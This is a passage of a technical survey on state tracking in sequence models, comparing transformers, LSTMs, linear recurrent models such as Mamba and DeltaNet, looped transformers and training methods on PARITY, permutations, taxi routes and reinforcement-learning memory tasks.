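The compression score is strict, because a pair fails if the model rejects even one of 30 continuations. If wrong rejections were spread evenly, a model that made them on 2.3% of continuations would score 0.50. The random-walk taxi model scored 1.00 when the test looked only one turn ahead, and 0.50 on full continuations.

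### A good map and a failed test

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that the original study's single pass over the random walks, which produced the 0.50, was too short for training to converge. After six passes, a standard transformer scored 0.65.

Beckmann and colleagues examined the original random-walk model's vectors for 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The vectors gave the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. Those failures came from errors the model made later, on long and unusual continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the vectors still gave the correct intersection 99.8% of the time.

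They also tested whether the model uses this information. They chose cases in which two intersections were each one turn from the destination, but in different directions, and replaced the vector for the taxi's real intersection with the vector for the other. The model made the correct turn for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the vector for a random intersection.

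The low compression score of the model trained on shortest routes does seem to reflect a poor map, because only 13% of intersections could be reliably read from its vectors.

Transformers do less well on a second test, which uses a small regular language. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on the moves of a walker along a line of five positions. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the models on a few labelled examples. A model that organises its knowledge by position should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that end at the same position.

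| Model | Same state, same label | Different states, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The next move each model rated most likely was always legal, so the differences didn't show up in ordinary prediction. The models tended to treat positions with the same legal moves alike, such as the three positions away from the ends of the line. The taxi model groups its intersections in much the same way but can still distinguish them, so this tendency doesn't prove that a model has lost the state.

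### Belief states in a transformer's vectors

Some of the best evidence that transformers represent states comes from hidden Markov models. These are machines that move between hidden states at random and output a symbol with each move. An observer can't be sure of the state, but can update a belief state $\eta$, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, after each symbol $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

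The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains, for each pair of states, the probability of outputting $x$ and moving from the first to the second. Multiplying by the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ gives the total, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a machine that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts without knowing where in the pattern the machine is would update like this:

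| Symbols so far | The 0 is next | The 1 is next | The random bit is next | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

All three histories give the same prediction for the next symbol, but not for the one after it. After 01, that symbol must be 0, while after 10 it is 0 with probability 1/4.

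Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict the output of machines with hidden states, then fitted a linear map from the transformers' internal vectors to the correct belief states. For one machine with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered that fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which history, the map's output collapsed to a point, so the original fit was not just a by-product of the vectors having many dimensions.

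Another machine that Shai and colleagues studied outputs two random bits and then their parity. It has 36 belief states, and the transformer represented them differently even though many give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between its representations closely matched the distances between true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched those between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The full arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

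The same structure appears in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with long strings from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief state at the last ten positions moved the predictions towards those the new state implied, while inserting a random one did not. However, the main model typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses the last three to five symbols. The paper also leaves open whether the extra information in the belief state affects anything beyond the next prediction.

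*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when several independent processes run at once, a transformer can represent a separate belief about each. For ten processes with three states each, this takes 20 numbers, while a single joint belief would take 59,048. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies processes that influence one another and finds that patching in a different belief about one process steers that belief separately from the others.

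### Why both findings can hold

Training gave the transformers in these experiments an incentive to represent the state at every position. In the machine with the fractal, each belief state gives a different prediction for the next symbol, so a model that didn't represent the belief state would predict worse at every step. The PARITY game gives no such incentive until the end symbol. Switching from rewards to next-symbol prediction would not change that, because the next random bit doesn't depend on the parity so far.

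Transformers trained only on final answers can answer correctly without representing the intermediate state in a form that a linear probe can read reliably. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes three small transformers trained this way on a multi-step task, all of which answered every held-out question correctly. In the one it examined, the best linear probe identified the intermediate state only 24% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing among the 16 possible values. The state may still have been there in a form that linear probes can't read. By contrast, *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) finds that when a model writes out each state in a chain of thought, input histories that lead to the same state activate almost the same neurons.

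A belief state at every position still doesn't imply that the model obtained each one by updating the last. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer builds the fractal. Attention starts from the belief an observer would have without any symbols and adds a separate correction for each past symbol:

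$$P(s_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \big[P(s_t \mid x_i) - P(s_t)\big]$$

The feed-forward layer then adjusts the result to nearly the right shape. In one of the machines, the weight of a symbol shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step into the past, so a symbol five places further back counts for about 5% as much. The model does the whole calculation in parallel and never updates the previous belief.

This method works because old symbols gradually stop mattering and each symbol is informative by itself, but neither is true of PARITY. Knowing one bit of a random 25-bit string leaves the parity at fifty-fifty, so every correction in the sum is zero. The success of transformers on the fractal is therefore weak evidence about whether they can track parity over long strings.

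Training a transformer to output the state at every step doesn't guarantee that it learns a reusable update either. The transformers that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained this way, with aligned labels, still had sharing factors close to 1.

The most direct test is to insert a state, feed in one symbol, and see whether the correct next state appears. For PARITY, inserting Odd and then reading a 1 should produce Even, at position 500 as well as at position 5. Beckmann and colleagues did this with the taxi model, averaging out the rest of the route so that the result didn't depend on a particular history. For 77% of streets, inserting an intersection and feeding in a turn strengthened the representation of the correct next intersection more than any other. They also found that the model estimates its position from its own earlier position estimates, because erasing those made the current intersection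 harder to read, while erasing the record of past turns did not. So a 48-layer transformer trained on 91 million random routes learned something close to a running state.

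## Ways to make a model keep a state

Attention does not push a model to compress earlier input, so researchers have tried to encourage compression by changing the architecture, the training loss, the order in which parts of the model learn, and the text the model has to write.

### Linear recurrence that can flip a sign

An LSTM already has this pressure, but its update is non-linear, so a computer has to process a string one symbol at a time, which makes training on long texts slow. Newer recurrent models such as Mamba and DeltaNet use a linear update:

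$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

Two linear updates in a row combine into a single linear update. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring segments in a tree, as we did for 10110100, and finish a long string in a few parallel rounds. But the form of the matrix $A$ limits which states the model can track.

PARITY needs only one number. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give this rule, starting from $h_0 = 0$:

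- On reading 0, $h_t = h_{t-1}$.
- On reading 1, $h_t = 1 - h_{t-1}$.

On 10110100, $h$ takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, just like the automaton. The rule depends on the second line multiplying $h$ by −1. If the multiplier can't be negative, $h$ never alternates on a string of 1s. With a multiplier of 0.5 and an added 1, it goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles near 2. With a multiplier of 1 or more, it keeps growing. In both cases, at some length the model lacks the precision to tell an odd number of 1s from an even one.

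Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent model with finite precision and any fixed number of layers can recognise PARITY at every length only if some matrix $A(x)$ has an eigenvalue (a factor by which the matrix stretches some direction) that is negative or not a real number. Mamba and DeltaNet originally allowed only eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The remedy is to replace each eigenvalue $s$ with $2s - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1. This change requires no extra computation.

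Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on 40 to 256. These are the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Range of factors | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
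| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The sign also has to depend on the symbol. The LRU in the games, which Lu and colleagues favoured for control tasks, multiplies by the same $\Lambda$ at every step. A fixed factor of −1 would flip the sign at each 0 as well as each 1. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that fixed factors fail on PARITY too, at least if their angles in the complex plane are rational. The LRU's lead over the GPT on PARITY therefore probably didn't come from a rule that works at every length. The recurrence could have added up the 1s and the layers after it decoded the total, which again amounts to the table of counts.

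*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* proves that models like Mamba, with non-negative factors that depend on the symbol, can handle exactly the regular languages that contain no groups. That excludes PARITY and SYM(5) but includes EVEN PAIRS and (ab+aabb)\*. The transformers of Yang and colleagues failed on (ab+aabb)\* beyond their training lengths. A linear recurrence can overwrite its memory, which counting programs cannot do.

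The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Mamba was trained on strings of up to 50 symbols from 18 regular languages. At lengths 51 to 100, it was perfect on the 11 languages that contain no groups but did badly on the other seven. LSTMs had been perfect on all 18.

### Matrices for SYM(5)

A diagonal matrix rescales each number in the hidden state separately. Diagonal matrices have the same product in any order, but order matters in SYM(5). *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that linear recurrent models with diagonal matrices, or with one matrix for all symbols, stay within TC⁰, as transformers do. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, these models also can't recognise SYM(5) at every length with a fixed number of layers. The paper gives two ways to avoid this limit, applying a non-linear function at every update or using a full matrix that depends on the symbol.

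A full matrix is enough because it can represent how a symbol changes the automaton's state. Five numbers can store the state, with a 1 in the place of the current state and 0 everywhere else, so that state 0 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The matrix for the symbol 0 moves every number one place to the right and the last one to the front. The matrix for the symbol 1 moves the first four numbers in the same way and leaves the fifth where it is. Multiplying by the eight matrices for 10110100 in turn moves the 1 to the place of state 4, as in the automaton.

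Full matrices are expensive, and DeltaNet uses a cheaper kind that changes the hidden state in only one direction, $v$:

$$A(x) = I - \beta\,vv^\top$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\beta = 2$, this is a reflection. With $v = (1, -1, 0, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the reflection swaps the first two numbers. The original DeltaNet keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so it can't swap two numbers, for the same reason it can't flip a sign.

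One swap per symbol is still too few for SYM(5), where a 1 takes three swaps and a 0 takes four. *DeltaProduct* (2025) applies several of these matrices for each symbol, and four are enough here by a theorem of Grazzi and colleagues. The amount of computation grows with the number of matrices.

When Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet to combine permutations of five objects, the results followed the theory quite closely. If each input either swapped two objects or left everything in place, one layer with negative factors learned the task fully. Without negative factors, a five-layer DeltaNet stayed accurate only slightly beyond the training length of 32. If the inputs could be any of the 120 permutations, no model got whole sequences right even at length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens gave DeltaNet four updates to carry it out. With this change, a five-layer model with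 negative factors stayed accurate to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations.

Allowing negative factors seems to do little harm on other tasks. Grazzi and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, and the models with negative factors performed about as well as the originals. DeltaNet got better at predicting code and mathematics with the change.

### Transformers that reuse one block

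A looped transformer keeps attention but applies the same block of layers again and again:

$$H_k = F(H_{k-1} + E(x))$$

Here $E(x)$ contains the input vectors and $H_k$ contains the vectors at all positions after loop $k$. The depth can grow with the string without new weights, so a fixed number of layers no longer limits the tree. Using the same function $F$ in every loop also favours a reusable update. But attention can still read the whole string in every loop, so looping doesn't force the model to discard the history.

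Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested this on five coloured balls whose owners swap them in pairs. The model has to say who holds which ball at the end. It trained on 2 to 10 swaps, with labels for the final answer only and one loop per swap. This is how often it placed all five balls correctly, averaged over three runs:

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
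|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Looped, four wider layers | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, seven layers (similar computing cost to the first) | 28.1% | 0.0% | at most 0.1% |
| Ordinary, twelve wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% | at most 0.1% |

Looping extends the range, but not by much more than a factor of three or four. Running extra loops at test time helped only a little. In one model, running a quarter more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the number of loops gave only 24.4%. Extra loops did not help that model on 40 to 80 swaps.

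The gain also depends on how the input represents a swap. When each swap was a single token, the one-layer model reached 90.6% without position codes and 18.0% with the usual sine and cosine codes. When each swap was a short sentence, the model could learn the training lengths only with position codes, and with them it got 0.3% right on 11 to 19 swaps.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internals of looped transformers that follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. One of their two designs works much like an automaton. It stores the current entity at the marker that ends the input, and its attention moves to the next relation in each loop. This continues past the training length of 12 tokens, but not indefinitely. On inputs of 30 tokens, the model took only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 correctly. When Liang and colleagues replaced the vector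 at the end marker with the one from a matching input of 20 tokens, this rose to 83.6%. The model could still use the relations, so the stored state must have deteriorated. After an error, these models did not reliably recover.

A looped model can also compute the right state and then lose it. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a looped transformer the transition table of a small automaton and 32 input symbols. The final answer was always right after 32 loops, but it was right 61% of the time after 33 loops and 22% of the time after 64.

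Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the computation itself was exact by swapping in a state from another input. At loop 8 they replaced the vector at position 8 with the one from the other input, and the model then gave that input's correct states and outputs at all 24 remaining positions. This worked for all 237 pairs of inputs in each of ten models. Training did not require the models to keep an answer after using it, because the loss covered only the last position. When the loss instead covered one randomly chosen position per example, the models had to keep early answers until loop 32, and accuracy at loop 64 rose to 99.8%. These models also got 83% of strings right at 64 symbols, twice the longest training length, and models trained with a random number of loops got 93%.

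### Feeding the last result into the next step

As Mozer and colleagues pointed out, a transformer's shallower layers can't use its latest result. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing connection. It divides eight layers into an encoder, which reads all the symbols in parallel, and a decoder, which also receives its own final output from the previous symbol.

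When models were trained on parity with at most 40 bits, two of the five ways of dividing the layers gave 100% accuracy at 256 bits in every run, while an ordinary transformer got 50%. On permutations of five objects with single swaps as inputs, the model with four encoder and four decoder layers was trained on 32 swaps and was 97% accurate after 256. At 512 swaps its average accuracy was 56%, with large differences between runs. It stayed close to chance when the inputs could be any of the 120 permutations.

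Without the feedback connection, accuracy fell to chance on both parity and swaps, but with it the decoder has to process the symbols one after another. Zhang and colleagues compromised by updating the feedback only after every fourth symbol, which made training steps more than twice as fast. Accuracy was still 99% on 64-bit parity, but fell from 100% to 20% after 64 swaps. The same trade-off between speed and serial computation separates an LSTM from a linear recurrent model.

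### Training each state to predict the next

A change to the loss can encourage a state without changing the transformer at all. In Next-Latent Prediction, a method from Microsoft Research, Teoh and colleagues train a small second network alongside the transformer. It receives the transformer's final vector $h_t$ and the next symbol $x_{t+1}$, and has to predict the transformer's next vector. If $\hat h_{t+1}$ is this prediction, the loss for one step is

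$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \lambda_1\, D(h_{t+1}, \hat h_{t+1}) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

The first term is ordinary next-symbol prediction. $D$ measures the distance between the real vector and the predicted one, and KL measures how much the predictions of the following symbol made from these two vectors differ. Both added terms treat $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target, so training can reduce their error only by improving the small network or by putting more useful information into $h_t$.

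Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts the next symbol perfectly from $h_t$, and the small network predicts the next vector perfectly from $h_t$ and the next symbol, then $h_t$ is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the string. In PARITY, suppose the verdict is added as a symbol after #. To predict the verdict, the vector at # must contain the parity. The small network has to predict that vector from the previous vector and #, and # carries no information about the parity, so the vector at the last bit must contain the parity too. The same argument applies to each earlier bit, back to the start. The method therefore gives the model an incentive to track the parity at every bit, while the PARITY game alone provides no such incentive until the end symbol.

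However, a belief state does not have to be compact. A vector that contained a copy of the whole string would also satisfy the theorem, since adding one symbol to the copy gives the next vector exactly. The limited size of the vector and of the small network pushes the model to compress, but these limits are not part of the theorem.

In practice the vectors did become more compact:

| Measure | Standard transformer | With Next-Latent Prediction |
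|---|---|---|
| Effective number of dimensions, taxi model | 160.1 | 52.7 |
| Compression test, taxi model | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Valid taxi routes when 75% of turns are random | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Arithmetic puzzles solved | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| Average over eight language benchmarks | 58.8% | 59.2% |

Some of these gains come from looking further ahead. A transformer that simply predicted the next eight tokens also reached 95.0% on the taxi routes, used an effective 57.7 dimensions, and solved 57.3% of the puzzles. Next-Latent Prediction had a clearer advantage when both methods looked only one extra step ahead, solving 54.8% of the puzzles compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction. On ordinary text the benefit was small, and next-token prediction got slightly worse.

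In the most informative experiment for state tracking, Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 even permutations of five objects. The new loss improved the transformer's accuracy within that length, but it still failed on longer sequences, even though it could attend to earlier symbols. When the small network ran on its own, taking only its first vector from the transformer and updating that vector with each symbol, it was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36. Through the new loss, the small network had learned a reusable update without being able to attend to earlier symbols.

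### Training attention last

Combining an LSTM with attention ought to give a model both a running state and access to the full history. Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, found that attention can spoil the state. Their models had to add a list of digits modulo 10, having trained on lengths up to 25:

| Model | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 100 |
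|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LSTM followed by attention | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LSTM and attention side by side | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Guessing gives 0.10. The trained hybrids use a solution that works over the whole history and fails soon after length 25, much as a pure transformer does. They do this even though each contains an LSTM that could solve the task alone, so attention would only have to pass on its answer.

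Dropping attention works poorly when the model also has to remember individual items. On a second task, recalling the value paired with a given key, the LSTM alone had an accuracy of 0.28 at length 100, compared with 0.89 for the LSTM followed by attention.

Phan and colleagues therefore trained the LSTM alone for 1,500 rounds of about 16,000 examples before switching attention on. On a task that combined the sum with the recall, the hybrids were more than 90% accurate at three times the training length. This may have worked because the LSTM already got the sums right when attention was switched on, so the remaining errors were in the recall and a shortcut for the sums would have done little to reduce them. Accuracy still dropped at length 100, which they attribute to attention becoming less sharp as the number of items grows.

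### Writing the state down

A transformer can also keep its state outside the network by writing it in a chain of thought. On PARITY, each step combines the last parity the model wrote with one input symbol. There are only four such combinations, however long the string is, so the network can repeat one small step.

Writing the parities takes extra time. A string of 1,000 symbols requires 1,000 further passes through the network, and each pass needs the result of the one before. Each written symbol also attends to the input and to everything written so far. In each attention head, reading the string takes about 500,000 comparisons between pairs of positions, and writing the parities adds about 1.5 million.

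Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers still failed on longer inputs when they wrote out their states, perhaps because they had to find the right input symbol each time. Writing each parity right after its symbol would avoid this search, because the previous parity and the new symbol would always be the latest two tokens. An agent in the PARITY game could do this by choosing "accept" whenever the parity so far is even and "reject" whenever it is odd, provided it receives its last action as input.

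Writing also removes small numerical errors. If the network gives the right parity a probability of 0.999 and writes the more probable symbol, the next step starts from an exact 0 or 1. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it writes the wrong parity once in a thousand steps on average, and every later parity is wrong until another error reverses it.

### How errors add up

Any model that updates a state imperfectly has this problem, and the earlier formula for errors in 1% of steps is a special case. Let $e$ be the probability that one update flips the parity by mistake, and $r_t$ the probability that the state is right after $t$ symbols. The state is right after the next symbol if it was right and the update worked, or if it was wrong and the update failed:

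$$r_{t+1} = (1-e)\,r_t + e\,(1-r_t)$$

Each step therefore multiplies $2r_t - 1$, the advantage over guessing, by $1 - 2e$. Starting from a correct state, the return on strings of length $n$ is

$$\frac{1 + (1-2e)^n}{2}.$$

| Error per step | Length 25 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 | Length 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

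Unless the update's error is zero, returns fall as inputs get longer, and making the update ten times more accurate only moves the start of the same decline to ten times the length.

On tasks with many states, a later mistake rarely cancels an earlier one. If each step fails with probability $h$, the chance of a completely correct run of $K$ steps is $(1-h)^K$, as Liang and colleagues note, so doubling the length squares the accuracy. The looped and feedback models did much worse than that:

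| Model | Shorter sequences | Expected at about twice the length | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, one layer | 90.6% at 11–19 swaps | 82% | 4.6% at 20–40 swaps |
| Jung and colleagues, four wider layers | 99.4% at 11–19 swaps | 99% | 35.1% at 20–40 swaps |
| Zhang and colleagues | 97.3% at 256 swaps | 95% | 55.7% at 512 swaps |

The risk of error per step must increase on longer inputs, because a constant risk can't explain these declines. This fits the deteriorating state vectors that Liang and colleagues found.

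To keep the error at zero, the update has to correct small deviations before they turn into wrong states, and a linear update can't do that. Suppose a hidden state of 0 stands for Even and 1 for Odd. The string 11 must return both to their original values. If its effect is linear, $F(h) = \alpha h + \beta$, then $F(0) = 0$ gives $\beta = 0$ and $F(1) = 1$ gives $\alpha = 1$. So $F(h) = h$ for every $h$, and a state that has drifted to 0.1 stays at 0.1. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* proves in general that an exact linear tracker can't shrink errors in the directions that separate its states. If imperfect weights push the state 0.001 in the same direction at every step, it is halfway to the wrong value after 500 steps.

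A non-linear update can pull the state back. Let the two states be close to 1 and −1, and let

$$h_t = \tanh(3\,a(x_t)\,h_{t-1}),$$

where $a$ is −1 for the symbol 1 and 1 for the symbol 0. The hidden state settles at 0.995 or −0.995. If something moves it by 0.1 towards zero, the error is 0.004 after one step and about 0.0001 after two. When the researchers added noise to the hidden states of trained models, those with non-linear updates removed it in a similar way, while the linear ones either shrank or enlarged everything together.

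They also measured how far each model could go after training on lengths up to 60. The table gives the longest tested length at which accuracy was at least 90%, for the better of a one-layer and a two-layer model:

| Model | Update | PARITY | Counting modulo 6 | Permutations of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | linear | 60 | 60 | did not learn |
| Mamba with negative factors | linear | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
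| Gated DeltaNet | linear | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | linear | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Full matrices with gates set by the symbol | linear | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network (tanh) | non-linear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The longest test was 1,000 symbols, so the linear models that reached that length may still fail on longer inputs. On PARITY, a model could meet a 90% pass mark at length 1,000 with an error of about 0.01% per step, but its return would then fall to about 0.55 at length 10,000. The non-linear network of van Rossem and Saxe still gave correct answers at length 10,000.

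## When keeping the full history earns more reward, and when it earns less

Agents more often need to work out a robot's speed from where it was a moment ago, or remember a sign from the start of a long corridor, than compute a parity. A transformer earned much less reward than recurrent models in a robot control experiment, but it beat them on the corridor task.

### Robots with half of their sensors hidden

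Lu and colleagues also trained their GPT, LSTM and LRU to control four simulated robots, called Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Walker. Each robot appeared in two tasks, one where the agent saw only positions and one where it saw only velocities. They converted each return $R$ to a score on which a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

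These are the average scores:

| What the agent sees | LRU | LSTM | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 139.7 | 140.3 | 135.0 |
| Only positions | 104.6 | 99.2 | 50.1 |
| Only velocities | 70.6 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Published average over the eight partly hidden tasks | 88.2 | 74.6 | 39.3 |

(The LRU's eight scores in fact average 87.6.)

The GPT did almost as well as the others when it could see everything, so it can learn to control these robots. It falls behind when it has to use the history. Lu and colleagues also trained the models to estimate a robot's state from recorded observations, without rewards, and the GPT again made the largest errors.

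However, recurrence alone did not guarantee a higher score than the GPT's. Lu and colleagues write that both recurrent models beat the GPT on all eight tasks, but in their table the LSTM scores lower than the GPT on three. On Ant with only positions visible, the LRU scored 81.2, the GPT 38.2 and the LSTM 5.7, although the LSTM scored 106.5 with everything visible.

These tasks also need little memory. The difference between the last two positions gives the velocity, and an agent can estimate a missing position from recent velocities. Ni and colleagues say the tasks need two steps of memory when positions are visible, while the GPT had a context of 64 steps. They found a similar gap between transformers and LSTMs on these robots and attributed it to slower learning.

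In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested how much the recurrent part of a model has to learn by freezing it at its random starting weights and training only the other layers. On seven robot tasks with positions or velocities hidden, a frozen LRU earned 95% of the return of a trained one. For the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, the figure was 92%. Even without training, a recurrence mixes recent observations into a vector from which later layers can extract what they need. They also cite earlier work in which frozen recurrent networks failed on counting tasks. Success at robot control is therefore weak evidence that a recurrent model has learned to track state in the way PARITY requires.

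Lu and colleagues' comparison supports using the LRU in practice with their settings and budget. But they tried only one network size per model on these tasks and one learning algorithm (TD3, which suits continuous actions), and they trained for 1.5 million steps. They took their settings from an earlier project on recurrent agents, which may not have suited the GPT. They also note that a sequence model has to be paired with an appropriate learning algorithm. Longer runs, with settings tuned separately for each model, would show whether the GPT only learns more slowly than the LRU.

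### One cue at the start of a corridor

In the passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the first step which of two goals is correct. It then walks down a corridor and has to turn towards that goal at the end. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal and a small penalty for every step on which it is behind schedule. A perfect agent has a return of 1, and the best agent without memory has a return of 0.5.

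Ni and colleagues trained transformers that solved this task at every length they tried, from 50 to 1,500 steps. Their LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps, with returns below 0.5. An agent that walked correctly and then guessed would earn 0.5, so these LSTMs had both forgotten the cue and failed to learn to walk down the corridor reliably. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with all three of their models, only the GPT solved the longest corridor.

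Besides the agent's position, the state in this task contains only one bit, the cue. A recurrent model has plenty of room for that bit but struggles to keep it intact through every update. If each update preserves 99% of the signal, 8% is left after 250 steps and less than a millionth after 1,500. The training signal travels back through the same updates, so it can fade in the same way before the model learns to protect the cue. Attention can fetch the cue directly from the first step, as it can fetch the first symbol in EVEN PAIRS.

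Recurrent models differ in how long they can retain one bit of information. Wang, He and Jin gave agents a bit, then a run of zeros, and rewarded them for reporting the bit at the end. The LRU always succeeded at delays of up to 512 steps, its frozen version at up to 256, and both the frozen and trained GRUs at up to 128.

### Remembering a cue and learning to look for it

Ni and colleagues distinguish memory from credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a reward. They define a task's memory length as how far back the agent has to look, and its credit assignment length as the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives.

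In the passive T-Maze, the memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is 1 because every wrong step brings an immediate penalty. Credit assignment is similarly short in the regular-language games, because no action before the end symbol affects the reward.

Ni and colleagues then moved the cue one step to the left of the starting point. In this active T-Maze, the agent must first walk away from the goals to see the cue, and the benefit appears only at the end. Both the transformer and the LSTM failed at 250 steps. The transformer could remember a cue for 1,500 steps, and its returns show that it reached the end of the corridor, so it failed because it didn't learn that the detour was worthwhile. Extra layers helped at lengths of around 100 but not at much greater lengths. An agent that never learns to collect the information therefore gets no extra reward from keeping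 the full history.

### When a linear update is enough

The belief state is all an agent needs to act optimally, but Bayes' rule updates it non-linearly, so it is surprising that the LRU, whose recurrence is linear, succeeds on robot control. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proved that the update becomes linear if the environment is deterministic and the memory stores logarithms.

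Suppose that each hidden state leads to exactly one next state and that no two states merge. Let $w_k$ contain the logarithm of each state's probability, up to a constant that is the same for all states. Then

$$w_k = P\,w_{k-1} + \log e(y_k),$$

where $P$ moves each entry to the place of the next state, and $e(y_k)$ gives the probability of the observation $y_k$ in each state. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, which becomes addition for logarithms. In a random environment, several states can lead to the same next state, so the update has to add up their probabilities first, and the logarithm of a sum is not linear. Here the sum has only one term.

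For example, take a machine that alternates between states A and B, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time. An observer can keep one number, the log-odds of A against B, starting at 0. At each step after the first the number changes sign, because the machine switches state. A reading of A adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and a reading of B subtracts it:

| Reading | A | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of A | 2.2 | −4.4 | 2.2 |
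| Probability of A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The second B contradicts the earlier readings, so the observer becomes less certain, exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

If actions affect the hidden state, each action needs its own matrix $P$. The memory needs only one number per hidden state. When transitions go wrong with a small probability of order $\varepsilon$, the linear update is no longer exact, but a version that slowly discounts old evidence can still identify the true state. Its long-run error rate is of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as the best possible filter's.

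Zhao and colleagues tested this in a game with 12 positions on a ring, where the agent sees only a noisy signal from one of four beacons. An agent with the hand-built linear memory quickly earned a high return, though one with the exact belief state did slightly better. A standard linear memory that had to learn its own update earned less, even when it stored 256 numbers instead of 12.

The theorem explains why a linear memory can be enough, but not why a transformer should earn less. If $P$ is fixed, writing out the update gives

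$$w_k = P^k w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} P^{\,k-i} \log e(y_i),$$

so each past observation makes a separate contribution that depends on its age. Attention can also combine separate contributions from the whole history. The passive T-Maze satisfies the theorem's assumptions too, as Zhao and colleagues point out, yet Lu and colleagues' LRU failed in the longest corridor. At the other extreme, if the next state is completely random, the past contains no useful information and neither kind of memory helps.

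### The trade-off between recall and compression

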